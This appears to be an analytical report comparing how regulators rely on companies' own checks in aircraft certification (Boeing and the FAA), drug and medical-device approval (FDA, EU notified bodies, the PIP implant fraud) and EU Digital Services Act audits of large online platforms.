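The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but tried to make the employees who act for the FAA more independent. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has required the FAA to approve each person an aircraft manufacturer selects for this role. The company still chooses the candidates and pays them. The law also gives these employees FAA advisers they can contact directly and lets the FAA fine managers who interfere with delegated work.

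Other provisions more directly address what went wrong on the MAX. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must do its own review of the safety assumptions behind it, including how pilots are likely to react. Under this rule, the FAA would have reviewed the four-second assumption, but its staff would still have needed the simulator result to see how weak it was.

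The law also set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with ODA units. Its February 2024 report on Boeing found that a reorganisation of the unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions on pay and on whom to furlough first. Employees also doubted that safety messages from senior management matched what happened in practice. FAA approval can keep unsuitable people out of the unit, but it does little to protect members from retaliation when the company sets their pay.

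The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) avoids this double loyalty. A European manufacturer such as Airbus must have its own engineers check designs independently of the designers, but these engineers never act as EASA's agents. The company declares in its own name that the design complies. EASA chooses which parts of the design to examine based on how new, complex and critical they are, accepts the company's declaration on the rest, and issues the type certificate. The manufacturer can approve minor changes alone. This arrangement makes responsibility clearer, but the company still pays the people who check most of the details. It also did not protect Europe from MCAS, because EASA had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the MAX. EASA carried out its own review and flight tests before it let the aircraft return to service in January 2021.

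### The door plug and the final certificate

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the record that would have prompted an inspection after it was closed. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also found that the FAA's surveillance had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with how workers removed parts.

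The design was sound in this case, and the FAA had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate itself. It had taken that job back from Boeing for every MAX in 2019, and in 2020, as it prepared to let the aircraft fly again, it promised to review each newly built one in person. But a final inspection can easily overlook missing bolts behind a cabin wall, and the paperwork did not record the opening. Having the government issue the final approval was little help when the evidence behind it was incomplete. NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse had similarly depended on what the operator told them.

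The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in the factories and limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspectors reviewed the production lines, according to Fortune (2025). The agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off an aircraft the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member's refusal is mildly encouraging, but the alleged pressure came about three years after Congress made such interference punishable.

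The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. Officials tried to restore the company's authority in August 2023, but the door-plug accident ended that attempt. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections.

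The next attempt at delegation was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, which the FAA (2025) called limited delegation. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It returned the task of issuing them to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

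Alternating weeks are a sensible test because the FAA and Boeing's unit inspect aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But the FAA's announcement gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected. Boeing's unit also knew that the FAA was watching and that the unit's authority depended on the outcome. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the unit will behave after several years without incident, when orders are late and fewer people are checking its work.

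The FAA has been more directly involved in judging recent designs. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' interaction with the aircraft (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. Boeing had unveiled it in 2017 and expects the first deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Technical problems caused some of the delay, so its length is a poor measure of how strict the FAA has become, but the wait has harmed airlines and Boeing.

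Boeing's ODA covers design work as well as finished aircraft and runs for three years from May 2025. FAA inspectors remain in Boeing's factories. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that, as of 23 November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit of its new 737 production line in Washington state before deliveries from it could begin. Once deliveries begin, Boeing's own unit can issue the final certificates.

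## Medicines and medical devices tested by their makers

Like Boeing, drug and device companies produce nearly all the evidence about their own products. In the United States, however, a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rules on that evidence, and company employees never do so on the government's behalf. In the European Union, public regulators also judge new medicines, but private certifiers judge most higher-risk devices, such as hip implants and pacemakers. The manufacturer chooses the certifier and pays it.

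### A drug application at the FDA

When a company sponsors a trial of its new heart failure pill, it designs the trial, pays for it and is responsible for its conduct. Before the first patient takes the pill, the company must send the FDA its animal data and trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

Congress and the FDA write the standard. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and FDA rules and guidance explain what kind of trial can provide that evidence. The sponsor writes a detailed trial plan, which it usually discusses with the FDA before the large final trials. It can ask the FDA whether a trial's design, size and planned analysis could support approval. Once the FDA agrees in writing, it can normally withdraw its agreement only if a serious new scientific issue arises. The sponsor therefore helps write the standard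 for its own drug, but the two sides settle the criteria for success before anyone knows the result.

The sponsor then collects the evidence, paying doctors and hospitals to run the trial. Suppose 4,000 patients take part, half on the pill and half on a placebo. Over a year, 160 patients on the pill and 200 on the placebo go into hospital, or 8% against 10%. If the pill did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, below the usual 5% limit. But 100 patients on the pill stopped coming to the clinic, and the sponsor counted them as having stayed out of hospital. If only five of them went into hospital elsewhere, the result would no longer fall below the 5% limit, and if 40 did, both groups would have the same rate of hospital admission.

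The FDA can detect this because sponsors submit data for each patient and FDA statisticians rerun the analysis. A summary that gave only the 8% and the 10% would have hidden the problem. European drug regulators have traditionally relied more on the sponsor's own analysis.

FDA inspectors also visit the factory and some of the trial sites, where they compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. In 2002 they visited the doctor who had recruited the most patients, over 400, for a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. They found signs of fraud, and she later went to prison. But when the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers in January 2003, it didn't mention these findings. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years.

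FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists judge the application, sometimes after consulting a committee of outside experts. The agency then approves the drug or sends the sponsor a letter listing the problems. These rejection letters were usually secret until July 2025, when the FDA published more than 200 of them.

The company pays a fee of more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data, but it can't choose another reviewer. The fees can still influence the FDA's priorities, because the agency negotiates performance goals with industry when Congress renews the fees. Zuckerman (2025), in *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, objects that these goals stress speed and says they should also measure whether patients are protected from unsafe or ineffective products.

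Close contact with a sponsor can also affect a regulator's judgement. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because early data suggested they would fail. Fuller data showed slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. FDA staff worked with Biogen on the reanalysis, and a congressional investigation later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in a year. The FDA's own statistical reviewer objected, and none of the 11 outside advisers supported treating the favourable trial as the main evidence.

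The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It reasoned that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. FDA staff had told the advisers that the agency was not treating amyloid removal as a sign of likely benefit. The agency thus changed the standard after the results were in, which Biogen could not have done alone. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

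### How a notified body certifies a device

The EU's private certifiers are called notified bodies, because a member state notifies the European Commission when it designates one. A firm that wants the role applies to an authority in its own country. Experts from the Commission and other member states join that authority in checking the firm's staff, procedures and independence. Designation covers only the types of device the firm is competent to assess. The national authority must check the firm every year and reassess it fully after three years, then every four years.

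A manufacturer of hip implants can choose any notified body in the EU that covers such implants. It cannot apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, although the manufacturer can still start with one that has a lenient reputation.

The manufacturer prepares a technical file that describes the implant's design, materials, risks, laboratory tests and clinical evidence. The notified body reviews the file against the general safety requirements in EU law, usually using technical standards from European committees. It generally reviews every file for implants and other high-risk devices, and a sample of files for many lower-risk ones. Its auditors also visit the factory to check how the company controls its suppliers and production and handles complaints.

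If the implant passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the implant and sell it throughout the EU. The auditors return at least once a year and must make at least one unannounced visit every five years. For the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts may comment on the notified body's clinical assessment. The notified body can disregard the panel's advice if it explains why.

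| Task for a high-risk device | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Congress and the FDA, with technical committees | EU legislators, with technical committees |
| Produce the evidence | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Inspect the factory | Mainly the FDA | Notified body |
| Judge the device | FDA | Notified body |
| Choose the judge | Nobody: the law assigns the FDA | Manufacturer |
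| Pay the judge | Manufacturers' fees and public money | Manufacturer |

EU law generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. There is some evidence that an inspector's familiarity with a firm also matters in government inspections. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* summarises a study of FDA factory inspections in which the risk of a recall rose by 57% after the same investigator's third audit of a firm.

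### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's design file and quality system. The file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the auditors. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance.

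French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 the French medicines regulator inspected the factory and uncovered the fraud. A court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013. The regulator, which supervised the market, had also missed the industrial gel for years, so the private certifier was not solely at fault.

The law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to review the design file and audit the quality system. It allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. A German patient sued, arguing that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then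 rejected the patient's claim, but in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that notified bodies can owe patients damages when they neglect their duties. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The Court of Justice's rule gave little protection against a company that hid the evidence well. Comparing the amount of approved gel bought with the number of implants sold would have been a better check. For instance, a factory that sells 20,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs six tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 1.5 tonnes of the approved gel, three-quarters of the implants contain something else. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make this kind of comparison during unannounced visits.

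An FDA investigator visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. The FDA's warning letter listed at least 11 deviations from good manufacturing practice and called the implants "adulterated". The investigator evidently found serious problems in a factory that a notified body had approved, although the letter concerned a different product from the one involved in the later fraud and doesn't show that the FDA would have caught that fraud.

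### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

In 2017 the EU adopted a new device regulation that made unannounced visits compulsory and required better clinical evidence. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again under stricter rules. About 80 notified bodies certified devices when the PIP scandal broke. Only 36 had qualified under the new regulation by early 2023, and about 50 by the end of 2025.

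Manufacturers had to replace their old certificates, and there were too few notified bodies to review the applications. Manufacturers held about 22,800 certificates under the earlier rules, more than 21,000 of which were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Reviews commonly took more than a year. Manufacturers complained that they were slow and unpredictable, while notified bodies replied that many files arrived incomplete.

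In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension kept hospitals from losing devices they relied on, but it also let manufacturers keep selling devices certified under the weaker rules until more than ten years after the EU decided to replace those rules.

The Commission proposed a broader revision in December 2025. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, though notified bodies would still review them periodically. Routine visits could be every two years instead of every year, and some could be remote. Unannounced visits would largely be limited to cases where the notified body had a reason for concern. The Commission expects lower costs and shorter delays, and many long-established devices probably do need less attention. But TÜV Rheinland had no obvious reason for concern about PIP, because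 the company was hiding the evidence, so the new limit would make unannounced visits less likely in the kind of case that led to their introduction. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a text.

### The FDA's outside reviewers

The United States has tried a limited version of private review. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) explains how it fits into American device law. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. About 99% of the FDA's device reviews follow an easier route called the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require prospective tests on people, and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial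 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that many AI-enabled devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

Under a 1997 law, manufacturers can send some 510(k) applications to an outside reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The reviewer works through the application with the manufacturer but, unlike a notified body, can only recommend a decision to the FDA, which then has 30 days to decide. The law excludes high-risk devices, permanent implants, and devices that sustain life.

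Few manufacturers use the programme. According to Miller and colleagues, its share of applications fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) records 67 such applications in fiscal year 2025, about 2% of the 3,465 510(k)s in FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. Nine reviewers are accredited, but two of them handled 65 of the 67 applications.

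One reason for the low uptake is that the FDA often repeated the work. In 2018 it set a goal that, by the end of fiscal 2021, 85% of files from outside reviewers would not need a second review, MedTech Dive reported. Miller and colleagues found that second reviews became more common during the pandemic. They also report that the share of files still awaiting a decision rose from none in 2018–2020 to 30% in 2022, though the recent files had had less time to finish. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of Accelerated Device Approval Services, which had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists no other withdrawals.

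From October 2022 to March 2026, outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 files that reached a final decision. The FDA cleared 203 and rejected nine, and manufacturers withdrew most of the others. The reviewers' unanimous recommendations may reflect the fact that manufacturers pay them, but manufacturers also fix problems before a file goes to the FDA, and some may drop weak applications. The FDA itself had rejected only 45 of the first 1,914 510(k)s it decided from fiscal 2025.

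In fiscal 2025 the FDA made 19 requests for more information on 61 files from outside reviewers. By September 2025 it had requested more information on 1,976 of the 2,989 applications it received directly, or 66%. The outside reviewers therefore seem to resolve many of the questions the FDA would otherwise ask, although their files may also be simpler.

Whether outside review saves manufacturers time is less clear. For fiscal 2024 applications, the FDA made its decision an average of 149 days after the outside reviewer received the file. The FDA's target for 510(k)s that year was an average of 124 days. It missed that target, so outside review was slower by less than 25 days, if at all. The mix of devices sent to outside reviewers may also differ.

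Recalls are the only available measure of whether outside review affects safety. *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (Maisel, 2011) compared clearances later followed by a recall with those that were not. Outside reviewers had handled 9.9% of the recalled group and 7.3% of the rest, which implies that the odds of a recall were about 40% higher for clearances they handled.

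This comparison of files from 2003 to 2009 was unadjusted, so a different mix of devices could explain the gap. Radiology devices, for example, made up 17.8% of the recalled group and 10.1% of the rest. If outside reviewers handled many of these devices, their record would look worse. But the law barred outside reviewers from handling life-sustaining devices, which were more likely to be recalled, and this should have made the reviewers' record look better. Maisel also attributes 28.8% of 510(k) recalls to manufacturing errors, many of which no reviewer could have found in an application.

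Recalls are a poor measure of review quality. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices despite a stricter review, probably because they are more dangerous to begin with. Companies also start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA has ordered only four since 1990, according to CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*.

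Miller and colleagues want the FDA to send more of the simple devices to outside reviewers, perhaps by setting a minimum share, so that its own staff can concentrate on complex products. They acknowledge that FDA reviewers could lose experience with the devices they hand over, and suggest that the agency keep some of each type. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) lends them some support from a different policy. It found no increase in severe adverse events after the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of device. But Rogers credits legal liability and product standards with replacing some of the work of review, and neither helps much when a device is too new to have a standard.

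### Fewer staff and more surprise inspections

The case for outsourcing is stronger if the FDA cannot staff its own reviews. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but it also cut support staff who arranged inspectors' travel. Device reviews still had the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, according to FDA financial data. The agency made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for the device programme and blamed the federal hiring freeze for the shortfall.

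Oversight after approval may be worse. *Recalls* (Newberger, Mullen and Walsh, 2025) summarises a December 2025 report in which GAO found that the FDA had too few staff to oversee device recalls adequately. This matters particularly for the 510(k) route, because when a device enters the market with little clinical evidence, its faults may appear only in use.

The FDA has meanwhile tried to make its inspections harder to prepare for. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories, which had often received weeks of notice, while American factories usually got none. The Commission's proposal would move Europe in the opposite direction.

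In February 2026, the FDA largely replaced its own quality rules for device factories with ISO 13485, an international standard that European manufacturers already use. Inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits, which the old rules normally let it withhold. In these records, they may find problems that the company already knows about. But employees who expect the FDA to read their audits may write less candidly, the same objection that American nuclear operators raise against publishing their peer reviews.

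## Online platforms audited by firms they hire

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, to have an outside firm audit them every year. Like a European pacemaker manufacturer, a platform chooses and pays the firm that checks it. But the platform doesn't need a certificate, so it stays online even if the audit goes badly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the binding decisions and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

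These rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports 28 such services. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. Its additional duties begin in January 2027 and are separate from the Commission's powers over AI models.

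### Broad duties and few benchmarks

Some of the duties are easy to check. A large platform must publish its number of EU users, keep a public database of its adverts, and offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling. If someone reports illegal content, the platform must tell them promptly what it decided and how they can challenge the decision.

The duties that matter most for safety are much vaguer. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists these as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and users' well-being. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Suppose a video platform finds that its feed keeps showing dieting videos to teenagers who linger on them,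 and it adds a button that resets the feed. The law doesn't specify whether a button is enough, or how many teenagers would have to use it. The platform has to guess, and its auditor has to decide whether the guess was reasonable. Deloitte, one of the main audit firms, notes in *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that platforms interpreted the law's terms in different ways.

Benchmarks are slowly appearing. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025. In the same month, a formerly voluntary code on disinformation became a benchmark for its signatories' compliance with Article 35, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recounts that when X argued that it needed further guidelines, the Commission replied that the DSA was enforceable as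 it stood.

### From risk assessment to audit report

The platform provides the first piece of evidence itself, by assessing its risks every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 37 then requires an independent audit at the platform's expense, as Google (2025) explains in its reply to its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and can serve the same platform for at most ten years in a row.

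*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes three risks that auditors were to weigh under the draft of the Commission's detailed audit rules, now Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

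Financial auditors often estimate the risk of an undetected error by multiplying three probabilities. If a complicated reporting system has a 50% chance of containing a serious error, the platform's checks miss 40% of such errors and the auditor misses 10% of the rest, the chance that a serious error exists and goes undetected is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. The calculation only works if the auditor knows what counts as an error, which is clear enough for a missing reply to a user but much less clear for harm to public debate.

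An auditor can test the platform's controls, for example by checking that a manager approved each risk assessment. It can also run substantive tests, which check outcomes directly, for example by reporting illegal posts and timing the replies. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the approach varied between duties and that some reports didn't explain it consistently. Zalando's auditor never considered the company's controls sufficient to support an opinion, so it always did at least some substantive testing.

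For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to Article 37 as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform normally has a month to reply. It can reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. It later publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply, but may remove confidential material.

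The Commission also collects its own evidence. As of January 2026, it had sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations based on the answers, according to KPMG. Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions study public material such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks. Researchers can measure things an auditor never looked at, if the platform gives them the data.

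### How X dealt with a critical auditor

FTI Consulting's 2024 audit of the social media platform X, the platform's first, was unusually critical. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) also covers X's audit in the next round.

Article 34 requires platforms to consider how their recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of all four. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce it when FTI asked. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed this policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI thought that leaving the posts up might also increase risk and expected X to assess both effects.

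FTI therefore gave negative opinions on X's duties to analyse these influences and to reduce the risks. It gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that X had created or kept them. FTI faulted X for a procedural failure, missing analysis, which is easier to establish than how much harm X's feed does.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties, arguing that FTI's findings might conflict with the eventual decision of the Commission, which had been investigating the same duties since December 2023. That was possible, but almost any reading of the law would have required X to produce the missing assessment.

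X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to a coalition of large audit firms called the European Contact Group. The group advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO's report, which X (2025) published, covers the ten months to the end of June 2025. BDO followed the group's advice, so it gave no opinion on the duties on which FTI had given negative opinions. According to KPMG, every conclusion BDO did reach was positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

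X could expect the new auditor to stay silent on the findings that X had refused to act on. Changing auditors can still be healthy, and some EU audit rules require it.

### Two full rounds of results

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, another small firm, audited Wikipedia. All 19 services published a second report in late 2025. Only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, had changed auditors. Four newly designated platforms published their first reports that year. The table gives KPMG's figures, with the percentages for overall opinions converted into numbers of reports.

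| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, published in KPMG's own magazine, *Compact*, gives an earlier count of 18 negative reports for 2024 instead of 16. That count probably includes the two reports that criticised the platform on some duties but gave no overall opinion.

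A negative overall opinion means little, because a single negative opinion on one duty is normally enough to make the whole report negative. If a platform had 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. A negative opinion on a duty can also be mild. The Google Play report that Google (2025) published has a grade for partial compliance, which counts as negative, and another for problems the company has since fixed.

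The opinions on single duties are more informative, and KPMG sees steady improvement in them. But KPMG itself audits platforms, and its percentages leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor finds that a platform meets eight duties and breaks two, 20% of its opinions are negative. If the next auditor gives no conclusion on those two, the share falls to zero even though the platform has changed nothing. X's change of auditor had this effect on the duties that FTI had criticised, so some of the improvement is artificial. However, most platforms kept their auditors, and some clearly fixed problems.

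In 2025, auditors gave no conclusion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks in about 17% to 18% of reports, and none on the general duty to protect children in 14%, usually because an investigation was open. Zalando's auditor also gave no conclusion on a high share of duties, but cited a lack of evidence.

Auditors were much harsher on precise duties. In 2025 they gave negative opinions to 43% of platforms on promptly telling people what was decided about their reports and how to challenge it, but to only about 5% on identifying systemic risks. The likelier explanation is that auditors can show that a reply was late but have trouble showing that a risk assessment was too optimistic, though platforms may also be better at assessing risks than at answering users. Auditors commented on the risk assessments of nearly half the platforms, which may be how they express doubts that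 they can't support well enough to give a negative opinion.

The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, Pornhub's auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, so Pornhub had evidently kept the firm after the first bad result.

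### What auditors had said before the fines

By 3 December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. None of the three had a recent audit opinion that clearly warned the public about the breach.

| Company and fine | Breach | What auditors had said |
|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading checkmarks, a poor advert database and barriers to researchers | BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation |
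| Temu, €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment in 2024 | No published audit report by December 2025 |
| AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of risks | KPMG gave no opinion on these duties in 2024 |

The blue checkmark once showed that Twitter had confirmed an account holder's identity, but X sold it to anonymous subscribers. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The Commission also found that X had restricted researchers' access to public data. Auditors gave no platform a negative opinion on researcher access in 2025, although KPMG says limited testing and open investigations reduced the value of those results.

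The Commission had an independent organisation buy products through Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. Many of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Temu called the €200 million fine disproportionate and said that the 2024 assessment no longer reflected its systems.

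The Commission also looked at outcomes at AliExpress. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, illegal products stayed on sale for weeks after someone flagged them, and sellers whom AliExpress had penalised could keep trading. An auditor who checked only that AliExpress had a penalty policy would have missed that these sellers could still trade. The company had also relied on a measure that didn't show whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back.

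Temu may have a similar gap. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu penalizes individual stores, even when one trader runs several. A trader who loses one store can therefore keep selling through the others, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026).

A case against Meta is at an earlier stage. On 3 December 2026 the Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta had done too little about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk in all four of its yearly assessments, and the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). EY audited both platforms but gave no opinion on their systemic risk duties in 2024, because the Commission was already investigating them.

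Meta rejects the findings and says that it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. By that count, it removed about 13 million only after someone reported them. These figures don't measure how many people saw the adverts or lost money to them.

These cases are a poor test of whether auditors can detect breaches, because the auditors often declined to judge. But they suggest that the Commission's decisions depended little on audit opinions. The Commission could order product tests and demand internal documents, and in X's case it also used evidence from civil society groups.

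### Critics, auditors and the Commission

Albert argues that most auditors dealt with the vague standards by checking procedures, namely whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to some measure. When auditors asked for improvements, they usually wanted clearer policies or better records. Three of the first reports recommended better rules for deciding when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't identify a feature that should have had one. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

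Critics also worry that auditors depend on their clients. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the large audit firms already had relationships with the platforms. X's change of auditor fits this concern, but 17 of the 19 platforms kept their auditor, even though nearly all received at least one negative opinion in 2024. This doesn't establish that the auditors are independent, because platforms may tolerate criticism of late replies and missing paperwork more readily than a finding that their main product is unsafe.

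The auditors defend giving no conclusion during an investigation by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. Missing evidence seems a better reason to add a caveat than to withhold a conclusion, since an auditor never sees everything and FTI managed to reach conclusions about X. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts the law allows auditors to withhold an opinion in this way, but by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

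Auditors partly agree with their critics that the standards are vague. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessments to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35 and asks for more guidance. More guidance would help, but auditors could also measure more. The 2025 paper *Doing Audits Right?* proposes that they sample a platform's content and check whether it is legal.

The auditor would need large samples. If 10 of 2,000 randomly chosen posts are illegal one year and 5 of 2,000 the next, the drop could easily be chance. A drop from 100 to 50 in samples of 20,000 would be strong evidence of a real change. Lawyers would have to read at least some of those posts, so the audit would cost more, but the auditor could then report whether illegal content fell after a platform introduced its measures.

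Critics of the Commission say it enforces the law too slowly. The Commission answers that its decisions must survive in court, and that it cares more about getting platforms to improve than about punishing them. On 30 November 2026, for example, it accepted binding commitments from Meta to make it easier to complain and to report illegal content (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Users may benefit sooner from such a settlement than from a fine that a company appeals for years.

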